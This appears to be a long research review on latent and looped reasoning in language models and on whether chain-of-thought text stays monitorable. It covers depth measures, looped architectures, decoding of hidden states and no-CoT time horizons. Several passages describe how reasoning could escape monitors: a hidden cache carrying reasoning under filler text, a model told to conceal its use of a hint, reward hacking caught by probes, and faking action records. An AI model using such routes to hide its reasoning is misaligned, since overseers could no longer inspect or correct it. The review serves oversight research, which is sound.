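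Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Of Thought Compression*, estimated the size of this effect for a simplified transformer with one attention layer. The part of the gradient that points to the right group of r inputs shrinks as m^(−r), where m is the number of positions. With n training examples, random noise in the gradient is about n^(−1/2) / m. The signal stands out from the noise only if, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor,

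n > m^(2(r−1))

With 100 positions, learning a dependency on two of them takes on the order of 10,000 examples, and learning a dependency on four takes 10^12. Writing out the reasoning steps keeps each dependency to two positions. Hiding some of the steps makes the remaining ones depend on more positions, unless the hidden vectors already hold the missing results.

Each written step also has its own training target. During training, the model sees the correct earlier steps regardless of what it would have written, so a mistake at step 3 doesn't interfere with learning step 10. Hidden steps have no targets of their own, because the training data contain no correct hidden vectors. If training scores only the final answer, one error signal has to correct every hidden step at once.

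Parity is an extreme case, since most tasks reward partial progress. In regression, for example, each loop can bring an estimate closer to the right value. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) proves that, for a form of regression from examples in the prompt, an idealised version of gradient descent converges exponentially fast to the best weights. The proof assumes a symmetric starting point and a restricted class of training data.

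### The depth that models discover and the depth they can execute

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how many hidden steps models can learn from final answers alone. The task uses a star graph, in which k branches extend from a central source node and each branch is a chain of m nodes. The prompt lists the edges in random order and names the source and the last node of one branch. The model must immediately output the first node on that branch. All branches look alike from the source, so the model has to trace the chain, for example backwards from its last node.

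Xu and colleagues trained each model at a single depth m, so it couldn't learn short chains first. They counted a depth as discovered if the model did significantly better than guessing for at least one of five values of k, from two to ten.

| Model | Deepest chain discovered |
|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 3 |
| Qwen 3-8B and Qwen 2.5-32B | 4 |
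| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with three worked examples and no fine-tuning | 7 |

The small transformer first learned to name any neighbour of the source, which is right one time in k. After that, its accuracy either jumped to nearly 100% or stayed at chance while the model memorised its training graphs. A lack of layers can't explain the failures, because versions with 16 and 32 layers also failed at four steps.

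Models could execute deeper strategies than they could discover. After learning five-step problems, the best models stayed above chance on problems of up to eight steps without further training. Models trained directly on six-, seven- or eight-step problems never did better than guessing. When a chain was too long, the models often named a node on the correct branch, but not the first one. This mistake accounted for 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's errors. The model apparently traced the path back from the target and ran out of steps before reaching the source.

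Xu and colleagues did not test looped models. Extra loops might help when a model runs out of steps, because it could use them to repeat the tracing operation. They wouldn't necessarily help it discover that operation, because the final answer would still be the only training signal.

Two changes in training let models learn much deeper chains. When the models wrote out the path backwards from the target, all the language models learned 20-step problems within about 20 weight updates. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* reports that small transformers learned at least 15 steps in a single pass when training mixed shallow and deep problems. This mixture requires easier versions of the same task but no written steps. However, larger graphs were still harder to learn, and larger models didn't make them easier.

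Xu and colleagues also tried to move the written path into the small transformer's layers by removing the path's nodes one at a time during training. This produced six hidden steps on graphs with two branches, but only three on graphs with three to five branches.

The gap between discovery and execution deserves more weight than the exact ceilings. The 32-billion-parameter models were trained once on each of 2,000 examples, in about 250 updates, and GPT-4o was trained on only 100. Success near the ceiling was also erratic. Qwen 3-32B solved five-step problems with four or five branches but was at chance with two or three, which should be no harder. This looks more like luck in individual training runs than a fixed limit, so more runs or more data might well add a step or two. GPT-5.4's figure is a lower bound because Xu and colleagues couldn't fine-tune the model, and it predates OpenAI's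 partly looped Astra.

Other kinds of hidden planning do improve with size. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* studied Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that larger ones plan ahead more. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" can represent that word early enough to choose "an" instead of "a". But this requires looking only a word or so ahead, so it is weak evidence about long chains of dependent steps.

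### Exact calculation and open options

Latent reasoning also seems to suit some tasks better than others. Hao and colleagues tested GPT-2 on GSM8K, which requires exact arithmetic, and on ProsQA, where the model must choose which of two conclusions follows from a set of interconnected logical rules. They measured the following accuracies, in percent.

| Method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| CoT | 42.9 | 77.5 |
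| Direct answer | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Coconut without staged training | 14.4 | 76.1 |

Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, attribute the contrast to how firmly a model commits at each step. Their measure is I, the probability of the most likely next token. The gap between the two highest token scores is at least

ln( I / (1 − I) )

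which is 4.6 at I = 0.99 and 0.4 at I = 0.6. A wide gap protects the choice from small disturbances, and choosing a token then discards whatever noise was in the hidden vector.

Commitment makes exploration harder. If B next steps are valid, an even-handed search would give each a probability of 1/B. The divergence of the model's probabilities from that even spread is at least

ln B + I ln I + (1 − I) ln( (1 − I) / (B − 1) )

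With four options, this is 0 at I = 0.25, 0.27 at I = 0.6 and 1.32 at I = 0.99, so a model can't be nearly certain and evenly spread at the same time. (Zou and colleagues state the bound for the divergence taken in the opposite direction, where it can fail slightly. For probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, that divergence is 0.057 and the bound is 0.059.)

Without token choices, noise can build up. Suppose each latent step multiplies earlier errors by L and adds fresh noise of variance σ² to each of d numbers. After M steps the expected squared error is

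dσ² · (1 − L^(2M)) / (1 − L²)

At L = 1.1, this is about 10 times dσ² after six steps and 440,000 times after 60. At L = 0.9, it never exceeds 5.3 times dσ². A contracting update therefore keeps the noise bounded, but it also loses earlier results.

The assumptions behind these proofs are less secure than the algebra. Zou and colleagues prove that small disturbances never corrupt CoT, but they count only disturbances too small to change the chosen token, so the result is true almost by definition. A disturbance that does change the token affects later steps. Their latent model computes each state from the previous one alone, whereas Coconut can attend to the question and its earlier thoughts. They also assume that CoT commits to one path, although sampling several CoTs can explore more than one. A low I doesn't imply a narrow gap between the top two scores. On GSM8K the latent model's I was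 between 0.2 and 0.5, where the bound on the gap neither guarantees protection nor rules it out.

Zou and colleagues also added noise to the hidden vectors. On GSM8K, even the smallest amounts of noise reduced Coconut's accuracy, while CoT's fell only after the noise reached a threshold. Coconut tolerated noise much better on ProsQA, which they attributed to exploratory tasks having more room for error.

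A simpler explanation is that the model hardly uses its latent steps on ProsQA. Cui, Dai and colleagues tested Coconut and three other latent methods in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026). For three of the four, removing every latent step at test time barely changed ProsQA accuracy. Coconut's 20-point lead over direct answering therefore probably comes from how its staged training changed the rest of the network, and is poor evidence that the model searches through hidden states.

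The exception was CoLaR, which trains each latent vector to match an average over several written tokens. Without its latent steps, its accuracy on ProsQA fell to about 50%, which is chance level. Cui and colleagues conclude that close supervision makes models use their latent steps, but that each vector then represents fewer alternatives.

Coconut's shortfall on GSM8K is better evidence for the trade-off, because exact calculation did get worse. But a different way of training hidden steps, which also doesn't choose a token between steps, has since removed most of that shortfall.

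### Training hidden steps on written ones

Earlier latent methods matched CoT on GPT-2 but fell behind on models with more than a billion parameters. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) give two reasons in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*. Methods such as Coconut still produce their latent vectors sequentially. They also supervise those vectors only loosely, and the vectors can drift away from useful computation as models grow. On a one-billion-parameter Llama model, Coconut scored 33.2% on GSM8K, not far above the 28.8% for answering directly.

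Fan and colleagues' method, LOTUS, puts 150 blank positions after the question, in six blocks of 25. Each block stands for one step of the solution. The whole model then runs over the blanks six times, following the rule

h(t) = f( E + h(t−1), question )

where f is the transformer, h holds the vectors at the blanks and E holds their learned starting values.

Training combines two losses. After the last loop, the first loss compares the output layer's prediction at each blank with the token in that place in a written solution. If the solution is "3 × 12 = 36" and then "36 − 8 = 28", the model must predict the first equation at the first block of blanks and the second equation at the next block, both at once. The second loss scores the final answer, which the model generates from the vectors at the blanks. At test time the model never turns the blanks into text.

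Li and colleagues argue that a blank token can't replace a reasoning step because its embedding is the same for every question. LOTUS's blanks start out that way too, but the loops fill them with results that depend on the question.

The table gives percent accuracy on GSM8K. CODI with SIM-CoT, the strongest earlier method with the same number of sequential steps, uses a separate decoder to tie each latent vector to a written step.

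| Model | Direct answer | CoT | CODI with SIM-CoT | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 19.1 | 42.7 | 42.6 | 44.1 |
| Llama, 1B | 28.8 | 58.4 | 56.1 | 57.3 |
| Llama, 3B | 38.3 | 71.5 | 62.3 | 70.0 |

At three billion parameters, LOTUS cut the gap with CoT from 9.2 points to 1.5, and its reasoning phase was 2.5 times faster. When the written solutions used full sentences instead of bare equations, it scored 68.1% against CoT's 68.4% and was 6.9 times faster.

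Most of LOTUS's lead over CODI with SIM-CoT came from the step targets, which added 6.7 points. With the same loops and blanks but only the final answer as a target, the 3B model scored 63.3%, just one point above CODI with SIM-CoT but 25 points above direct answering. Llama had presumably seen many written solutions before this training began, so the answer-only model didn't have to learn arithmetic from scratch, the way the small transformer had to learn path-finding.

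The number of loops mattered even more. Separate models trained with two, four, five and six loops scored 14.6%, 52.6%, 68.1% and 70.0%. With two loops, the model did worse than when it answered directly. Running the six-loop model for a seventh loop lowered its score slightly.

LOTUS's vectors also stay fairly readable. When the output layer was applied to each blank, its top choice matched the written solution's token 70.9% of the time. The vectors sometimes also held numbers from a different valid solution. This readability comes from the step targets, and nothing in the design would preserve it if later training rewarded only the answer.

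These results cover short problems with a known format. About 99% of GSM8K solutions have six steps or fewer, and LOTUS has six blocks. Fan and colleagues tested only mathematics. They trained the CoT baseline on the same short solutions, so it isn't comparable with the long CoTs of leading reasoning models. LOTUS beat CoT on average across three other mathematics tests, 63.9% to 62.1%, but CODI with SIM-CoT also had a higher average than CoT on those tests, despite being far behind on GSM8K.

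### A training problem or a lasting advantage

If the shortfall of latent reasoning is only a training problem, better recipes should remove it at any size. If readable steps have a lasting advantage, it should show up on long problems and on problems without written solutions. The two views predict different results for larger models:

| Test on larger models | Better training removes the gap | Readable steps keep an advantage |
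|---|---|---|
| LOTUS-style training on problems with hundreds of steps | Latent reasoning stays within a point or two of CoT | CoT pulls ahead as problems get longer |
| Star graphs, with only final answers as targets | Depth rises quickly with better training schedules | Depth rises by a step or two per generation of models |
| Hard tasks with no written solutions to learn from | Latent models learn them about as well as CoT models | CoT models learn them first |

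For short, known procedures, the evidence suggests that training is the problem. LOTUS closed most of the gap without a larger model. Answer-only training failed on star graphs, but they became easy once the model could write out the path. Li and colleagues matched CoT on a logic benchmark, with reasoning 54.4 times faster, by aligning latent tokens with the intermediate steps.

However, all of these recipes use written reasoning except mixed-depth training on graphs, which works only when someone can supply easier versions of the same problem. The newer method in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) refines all its latent vectors in parallel, but it also learns from written CoTs.

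CoT probably keeps an advantage in discovering strategies because a model can sample many different written attempts, and training can reward the ones that work. A deterministic loop produces the same hidden reasoning every time for a given prompt, so training has less variety to select from, although added noise might change that.

Written reasoning's advantage in discovering a strategy need not last once the strategy is known. A model could find a method by reasoning in text, and its developers could then train a looped model to carry it out without writing it down. Larger models would then do more of the familiar work in hidden states and write out mainly what is new or very long. Developers also have a reason to use both kinds of reasoning, because in *LoopCoder-v2*, combining a second loop with written reasoning raised scores by more than the sum of the two separate gains.

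## Measuring how much reasoning fits between readable points

If a model does familiar work in its hidden states and writes out only the rest, its chain of thought has gaps. Anyone who relies on that text needs to know how much reasoning could fit into a gap. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that in a standard transformer the gaps are probably too small for the planning that the most severe harms would require.

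### Why long reasoning has to pass through the text

Their argument has four premises:

1. The most severe harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack or a model copying its own weights unnoticed, take planning and reasoning.
2. Planning of this kind needs working memory, where the model can store intermediate results and build on them.
3. In a standard transformer, a result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only as text, so any long enough chain of serial steps has to pass through the CoT.
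4. Models learn from human writing, so they tend to use words in their CoT the way people do.

If all four hold, someone reading the CoT can see at least part of the reasoning behind a severe harm.

The third premise follows from the architecture and is the most secure. But "long enough" may mean a very long chain, since a few dozen layers could in principle merge a million shuffles in parallel. The fourth premise is an observation about current models, and Korbak and colleagues warn that more reinforcement learning on results alone could weaken it. They also leave the first premise open, because some dangerous actions require little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI with high-stakes tasks. Even if every premise holds, the harmful part of the reasoning might be short enough to stay hidden while the CoT shows only harmless steps.

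Models also write down reasoning that they could have done without text. Monitors have caught models writing "Let's hack" before cheating, and nobody knows whether those models needed to write it. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the propensity to think out loud from the necessity. The propensity could disappear if training rewards short CoTs or if a model learns that someone is reading, but the necessity lasts as long as the architecture limits what the model can do in one pass. Researchers have therefore tried to measure that limit.

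### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat everything a model computes while answering as one circuit. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding them or taking the larger, or applies a function to one number. Some nodes, such as written tokens, count as interpretable, and opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that passes through no interpretable node.

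The same function can have many circuits, so the definition uses the shallowest one whose size is polynomial in the number of parameters. Without the size limit, a giant lookup table would make any model look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound. The algorithm for this bound works as follows:

1. Start at an interpretable node and trace the computation back to the interpretable nodes before it.
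2. Add 1 for each simple operation on the way, and log₂ n, rounded up, for each operation that combines n numbers.
3. Keep the longest path, and repeat from every other interpretable node.

In a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output, the first hidden layer adds 2 because it multiplies and applies its nonlinearity. The second adds 4 because it also has to sum four numbers. The output layer multiplies and sums, which adds 3 and brings the total to 9.

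Brown-Cohen and colleagues applied this to Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text lengths, both by hand and with a program:

| Model | Bound by hand | Bound by program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The program takes seconds instead of hours but misses some shortcuts, such as folding the addition of a constant into a sum the network computes anyway. Doubling the text length adds only 20 to the depth of the largest model.

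The definition doesn't specify which nodes are interpretable, and the result depends heavily on that choice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two possible tests, both of which require judgement. One is whether people can answer questions about the computation from the node alone. The other is whether training tied the node strongly to human language and put little pressure on it to drift away.

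### A stricter test for readable output

Sheffield and colleagues replace that judgement with rules that a developer can apply before training a model. An output counts as readable only if:

- the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images;
- nobody has since added new symbols or continuous values to what it can express;
- nobody has modified the model to treat it as a code for some other kind of data.

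They also rule out sending gradients back through the output during training. Gradients would adjust the output in small steps towards whatever helped the next layer, with no pressure to preserve its meaning to human readers.

Sheffield and colleagues call the resulting measure NLS depth. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't affect it, even if the CoT turns into gibberish. This limitation comes with being able to know the number in advance. They recommend reporting NLS depth alongside direct tests of monitorability.

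Their gates are also more powerful. A gate can compute any function of two 32-bit values, and the circuit can have up to 10²⁶ gates. Of the 26 layers in Gemma 3 1B, 22 attend to the latest 512 tokens and four attend to the whole text of up to 32,768 tokens. Each of the 22 adds 45 for attention and 28 for the feed-forward network, or 73 in all. The other four add 79 each, because summing over 64 times as many tokens takes six more rounds. Choosing the output token adds 32:

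22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954

This is less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound for the same model, so depths are comparable only when the same rules produced them. For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a text of S tokens, a good approximation is

NLS depth ≈ L · ( 4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17 )

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. For Gemma 3 1B this gives 1,976.

No open-weight chain-of-thought model has a depth above 17,000. Across open-weight models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and active parameters grow as the square root of that compute, depth will rise by about 22% a year and double every three to four years.

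Much of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high figure comes from a long normalisation routine that can't do any reasoning, because it has no learned weights. Each of the model's 61 layers runs the routine twice on just 16 numbers, which adds 12,200 in total to the length of the longest path. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition.

### How depth grows with loops

With P layers before the loop, K inside it, C after it and R loops, the number of layers in sequence is

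P + R · K + C

In Sheffield and colleagues' approximation, a layer of width 4,096 reading 4,096 tokens adds 4 × 12 + 12 + 17 = 77 to the depth. The table uses this figure for the layouts of two real models. Their actual widths differ from 4,096, so the depths only illustrate the effect of looping.

| Layout | Loops | Layers in sequence | Approximate NLS depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn (2 + 4R + 2) | 1 | 8 | 616 |
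| Huginn | 32 | 132 | 10,164 |
| Huginn | 64 | 260 | 20,020 |
| Ouro 2.6B (48R) | 4 | 192 | 14,784 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 8 | 384 | 29,568 |

With many loops, the separate first and last layers add little to the depth, so doubling the loops almost doubles it. At the historical rate, doubling the depth would take three to four years, but the developer of a looped model can do it by changing a setting. With 64 loops, a model with Huginn's layout and only eight distinct layers would be deeper than any open-weight CoT model that Sheffield and colleagues measured.

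### Hidden states that cross from token to token

The calculation assumes that each loop reads only what earlier tokens stored in the same loop or an earlier one. Geiping and colleagues also described a memory-saving method that breaks this assumption. Suppose a model runs eight loops but has only four cache slots per token, so loop 5 overwrites the entry from loop 1, loop 6 overwrites the entry from loop 2, and so on. In its first loop, the next token then reads what the previous token stored in loop 5.

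Each new token can therefore extend the hidden chain by four loops. With four layers per loop, that is 16 layers per token, or about 16,000 after 1,000 tokens, even though no token gets more than eight loops. The written tokens could be meaningless filler while the reasoning continued in the cache. Sheffield and colleagues conclude that this variant's depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so the number of loops per token is reassuring only if the developer also discloses how the cache works.

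Other designs carry hidden state between tokens on purpose. In Coconut, 1,000 continuous thoughts make the computation about 1,000 times as deep as a single pass. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) keeps the token but merges its embedding with the previous top hidden vector, which the paper describes as a scratchpad "relieving the pressure to verbalize intermediate state". *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) also passes on the outputs of individual attention and feed-forward steps.

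Models of these last two kinds still write ordinary text, which may be perfectly readable. Sheffield and colleagues nevertheless assign full-bandwidth transformers a high depth, because these models have a path from token to token that bypasses the text.

*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) describes a design in which every token runs through 48 encoder layers and 48 decoder layers, but only the decoder carries its state forward. The longest path after t tokens therefore runs through 48t decoder layers, or 48,000 after a thousand tokens, while each token still runs through only 96 layers. Zhang calls this "infinite temporal depth" but acknowledges that it has not yet been shown to improve reasoning.

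A recurrent design can also be shallower than it looks. Mamba, an alternative to attention, normally updates a hidden state token by token, but its updates have a simple form that can also be computed in parallel with only logarithmic extra depth. Sheffield and colleagues therefore count it as only moderately deeper than a transformer, regardless of how it is run in practice.

### Why depth is only an upper bound

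A model may not use all of its available depth. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* tested Huginn on GSM8K with its written reasoning suppressed. Accuracy rose from 3.11% at four loops to 4.93% at 32, but was 4.62% at 256. Going from 32 to 256 loops increased the number of sequential layers from 132 to 1,028 without improving accuracy.

The formal definition partly allows for this because it measures the shallowest circuit for the function, not the number of layers that ran. Sheffield and colleagues accept a circuit that omits work as long as the model's outputs don't materially change. Under this rule, if a converged model gives the same predictions after 64 loops as after 32, a 32-loop circuit represents it. The extra loops add nothing to its true depth, although they increase the value of P + R · K + C.

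The number of loops such a circuit could drop depends on the tolerance. *Not All Loops Cost the Same* (2026) found that Huginn's states keep changing through loop 32. Their median distance from the loop-32 state fell to 0.1 somewhere between loops 15 and 20, depending on the task and whether the model was reading or writing.

Depth can also stay the same while hidden reasoning increases. If training teaches a model to do in one pass what previously took three written steps, its CoT gets shorter but its NLS depth doesn't change. A depth limit therefore caps how much hidden serial reasoning a model could do, and better training can bring the model closer to that cap.

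### What OpenAI has said about Astra

*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) traces the reports of recurrent depth in Astra to The Information, which cited an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development". Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, said if the reports were true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

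OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied with his "within a factor of two of GPT-4" statement. He didn't deny that the model uses recurrence, and when Hashim asked for details, OpenAI referred him to that statement.

If the statement covers every hidden path, it rules out anything like Coconut or a full-bandwidth transformer at scale. It is less reassuring about smaller changes, such as added depth. Sheffield and colleagues point out that open-weight models have barely become deeper since GPT-4. OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors.

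Pachocki also didn't specify whether he was measuring one token or a whole response. The two measurements are the same for an ordinary looped model, but with a shared cache they can differ by a factor of thousands. No public evidence shows that Astra shares its cache. A statement from OpenAI about the longest hidden path over a full response would settle the question.

### How much depth is too much

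The most cited threshold comes from Fabien Roger's *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts*. A model counts as reasoning mainly in text only if every path of more than 100,000 serial operations passes through words that at least some people can understand. Roger counts only heavy operations such as matrix multiplications, two for each attention block and two for each feed-forward block, so a pass through GPT-3 has about 400.

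Applying his count to the designs above shows how much they differ:

| Design | What it takes to reach 100,000 operations |
|---|---|
| Huginn | About 6,250 loops on one token |
| Coconut on the small GPT-2, with 12 layers | About 2,080 continuous thoughts |
| Recurrent Looped Transformer | At most about 520 tokens |
| Full-bandwidth transformer with as many layers as GPT-3 | About 250 tokens |

An ordinary transformer never reaches the threshold, because each token it writes is a readable point that ends the path. A model that loops only over depth would need far more loops than anyone has found useful, while a model with recurrence across tokens passes the threshold within a page or two of text.

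Geoffrey Irving, of the UK AI Security Institute, objected that this is a poor way to define hidden reasoning and suggested a threshold in the hundreds. He probably meant layers, since GPT-3 exceeds 100 on Roger's count. Huginn with 32 loops and Ouro with four would both exceed 100 layers, yet neither can do much hidden planning. A threshold that low would flag weak models, while Roger's would miss an ordinary looped model that had learned to use all of its 1,000 loops.

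Roger wanted to settle a forecasting question about whether early transformative AI would think mainly in text, not to say where danger begins. His unit also differs from NLS depth. By Sheffield and colleagues' formula, a pass through GPT-3 has an NLS depth of about 8,000, so 100,000 of Roger's operations correspond to an NLS depth of roughly two million. That is more than 100 times the depth of the deepest open-weight CoT model.

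A threshold for danger would have to be based on what a model needs to work out unseen to do harm, which could be much less than a complete plan. For example, a model that can think of a way to fake the record of its actions might then do the rest of its planning unmonitored. How much hidden reasoning that takes depends on the model's skill as well as its depth, so no single depth can serve as the threshold for every model.

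### Reading the hidden states

Opaque serial depth treats every hidden vector as unreadable, but some can be partly decoded. The looped model Huginn is well suited to this because it can answer after any number of loops, so its final layers can turn each loop's state into a prediction. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, did this for 30 loops on 260 four-choice questions, with each question's answers shuffled 25 times.

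When asked how to classify starfish, the model first spread its probability over all the options, then gave the highest probability to "fish", and finally to "echinoderm". It switched like this from one stable top answer to another in 32% of cases. The earlier answer was the option closest in meaning to the question 72% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Only 52% of switches ended at the right answer. Predictions took 54% more loops to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated.

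Cui and Ye read the model's leading answer at each loop and conclude that "the trajectory is readable". Their readings don't show why the answer changes, which a monitor looking for a hidden plan would need to know.

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* looked for intermediate steps in Huginn and found little evidence of them. For a sum such as 2 × 3 + 1, a model working step by step should represent 6 before 7. On 67 such problems that Huginn got right, the intermediate result and the final answer rose together in the decoded rankings, and the final answer usually ranked higher.

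The result also depended on the decoding method. Applying the output layer directly to the state after the fourth layer of the loop gave words such as "unity" and "friendships". Passing the same state through Huginn's two final layers before the output layer gave digits. After the first layer of the loop, direct decoding gave digits, and decoding through the final layers gave words such as "answer". Someone who chose the wrong method could easily conclude that a state was meaningless.

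*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* found similar pitfalls with a method that estimates how a small change in one state affects a later one. When the later state was Ouro's final state, the first three loops appeared to contain only punctuation. Using the end of each loop instead revealed meaningful concepts from the second loop onwards. In Huginn, readings were reliable only about two loops ahead.

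*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) points out that correctly decoding a value from a state shows that the value is there, but not that the model uses it later. Establishing that the model uses it requires an intervention, such as changing the state and checking whether the answer changes.

Fatima's *When Depth Adds Nothing* demonstrates a further problem with monitoring by probe, using a looped model with 2.3 million parameters. The model was trained with reinforcement learning on a task in which some inputs leaked a way to get the reward. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read the hidden state, then detected the exploit perfectly after every loop, so monitoring the loop appeared to work.

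However, probes on the model before reinforcement learning were also perfect, as were probes on the input embeddings, before any loop had run. A single bit recording whether the input contained the leak was almost as good. The probes had detected the opportunity to cheat, which was visible in the input, so the loop added no information. Fatima argues that every study of this kind should include an input baseline. The experiment did not test whether probes could detect a plan that a model forms inside the loop, because the task didn't require one.

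### Whether deeper loops make the text less informative

The written CoT of a looped model can still be useful to a monitor. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tests how useful it is by varying the number of loops in Ouro's Thinking models. In five of the eight tasks, the prompt included the right answer as the user's guess, and a monitor checked the CoT for an acknowledgment that the model had relied on it.

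Their score adjusts for questions that the model could have answered without the hint. If the hint raises accuracy from 40% to 80%, at least half of the correct answers depend on it. A monitor that flags half of the correct answers therefore scores 100%, and one that flags 30% of them scores 60%.

When the prompt also told the 1.4-billion-parameter model to conceal its use of the hint, the score fell with more loops on three tasks:

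| Task | 4 loops (%) | 8 loops (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9 | 41.8 |
| Science | 40.8 | 23.6 |
| Engineering | 54.4 | 43.6 |

The other five tasks showed weaker or different trends. Ouro finished its training with four loops, so the declines may come partly from running it outside its training range. A general breakdown seems unlikely, because accuracy stayed similar on most tasks and changes in accuracy didn't track changes in the score.

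Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no evidence that the looped models were systematically harder to monitor. The models also differ in training data and writing style, so the comparison could miss a modest effect.

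## Forecasting how capable unread reasoning can become

Opaque serial depth limits how much reasoning a model could do between readable points, but a forecaster also needs to know how much models actually do. The most direct measure is the no-CoT time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes with a 50% success rate without writing out any reasoning. *Think Fast* (June 2026) measured this horizon across many models and estimated how quickly it grows.

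### Minutes of human work without a written step

The tasks in *Think Fast* cover mathematics, science questions, visual and logic puzzles, chess, crosswords, programming and computer security. Most require a single-token answer, such as the letter of an option, which suppresses CoT about as cleanly as possible because the model has no text of its own to read before it answers. A smaller group of tasks needs longer output, such as a program, which the model must begin at once. These tasks are a weaker test because a half-written program also records partial results, and the headline figures exclude them.

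Each problem has an estimate of how long it takes a person. After correcting scores for lucky guesses, the researchers fitted a curve that can be written as

P(success) = 1 / ( 1 + (t/h)^s )

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon and s measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the model succeeds half the time.

GPT-5.5's estimated horizon was just over 3 minutes, with a 95% interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. The horizon of leading models doubled every 373 days, with an interval from 167 to 691 days. Across 35 open-weight models, a doubling of the horizon was associated with 4.2 times as many parameters or 1.3 times as many layers. According to the paper, these relationships are confounded because larger models tend to be deeper and newer, and to have better training data. The figures therefore don't show the effect of changing only one of these factors.

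### Three more years of the same trend

Three years are 1,096 days. At the central rate, the horizon would grow to

3 × 2^(1,096/373) ≈ 3 × 7.7 ≈ 23 minutes

| Doubling time | Doublings in three years | Horizon in mid-2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 167 days | 6.6 | 4.7 hours |
| 373 days | 2.9 | 23 minutes |
| 691 days | 1.6 | 9 minutes |

The starting point is uncertain, though the table treats it as known. At the central rate, the forecast is about 6 minutes from the low end of GPT-5.5's interval and about 8 hours from the high end.

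Models that are allowed to write out their reasoning can complete much longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours, and that this figure doubles about every 3.6 months. That is some 500 times GPT-5.5's no-CoT horizon, although the ratio is only rough because METR's tasks are mostly software projects. The difference in growth is easier to interpret. Horizons grow tenfold a year at METR's rate, compared with twofold in *Think Fast*. If both rates held, unread reasoning would cover a shrinking share of what models can do, even as its own horizon grew.

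### Astra's jump

The *Think Fast* trend may already be out of date. Researchers have since run Astra on 37 of the suite's benchmarks, 31 of them with single-token answers. Astra scored 98% or more on ten, compared with four for GPT-5.5.

| Task, no CoT | GPT-5.5 (%) | Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of up to ten links | 63 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 28 | 92 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder visual puzzles) | 1 | 55 |
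| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64 | 89 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3 | 15 |

Fitting the usual curve to the single-token tasks gives a horizon of 2.5 hours, but that figure is hard to believe because the curve is very shallow (s = 0.276). It puts Astra's success rate at 80% for tasks that take a person one minute and 35% for tasks that take 24 hours. The suite contains almost no tasks that long, so there are few results to pull the curve down at that end.

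The researchers tried two corrections. When they added ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra failed all of them, the estimated horizon fell to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. When they instead dropped the benchmarks on which scores hardly varied, the estimate fell to 9 minutes. Their own guess is 15 to 40 minutes. The assumption that Astra would fail every added benchmark is questionable, because it might well solve some two-hour tasks. With one imaginary benchmark instead of ten, the estimate is still above an hour. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) separately estimated Astra's horizon on mathematics at about 30 minutes, but warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

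At one doubling every 373 days, going from 3 minutes to 19 would take about 2.7 years, and reaching even 8 minutes would take 1.4 years. Astra appeared about three months after *Think Fast*, so a forecast of 23 minutes for 2029 looks too low. Restarting the same trend from 19 minutes gives about 2.4 hours by September 2029. One model isn't enough to tell whether the trend has become steeper or has only jumped once.

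The gains were also more uneven than the average suggests. Astra followed ten links without error. GPT-5.4 had managed seven steps on the star graphs, but that task was harder because the model first had to find a way of searching. Astra gained only six points on Sudoku, which usually takes repeated guessing and revision. How long a person takes on a task is evidently a poor guide to how many dependent steps it requires, since a science question may take several minutes of recall and very little sequential work.

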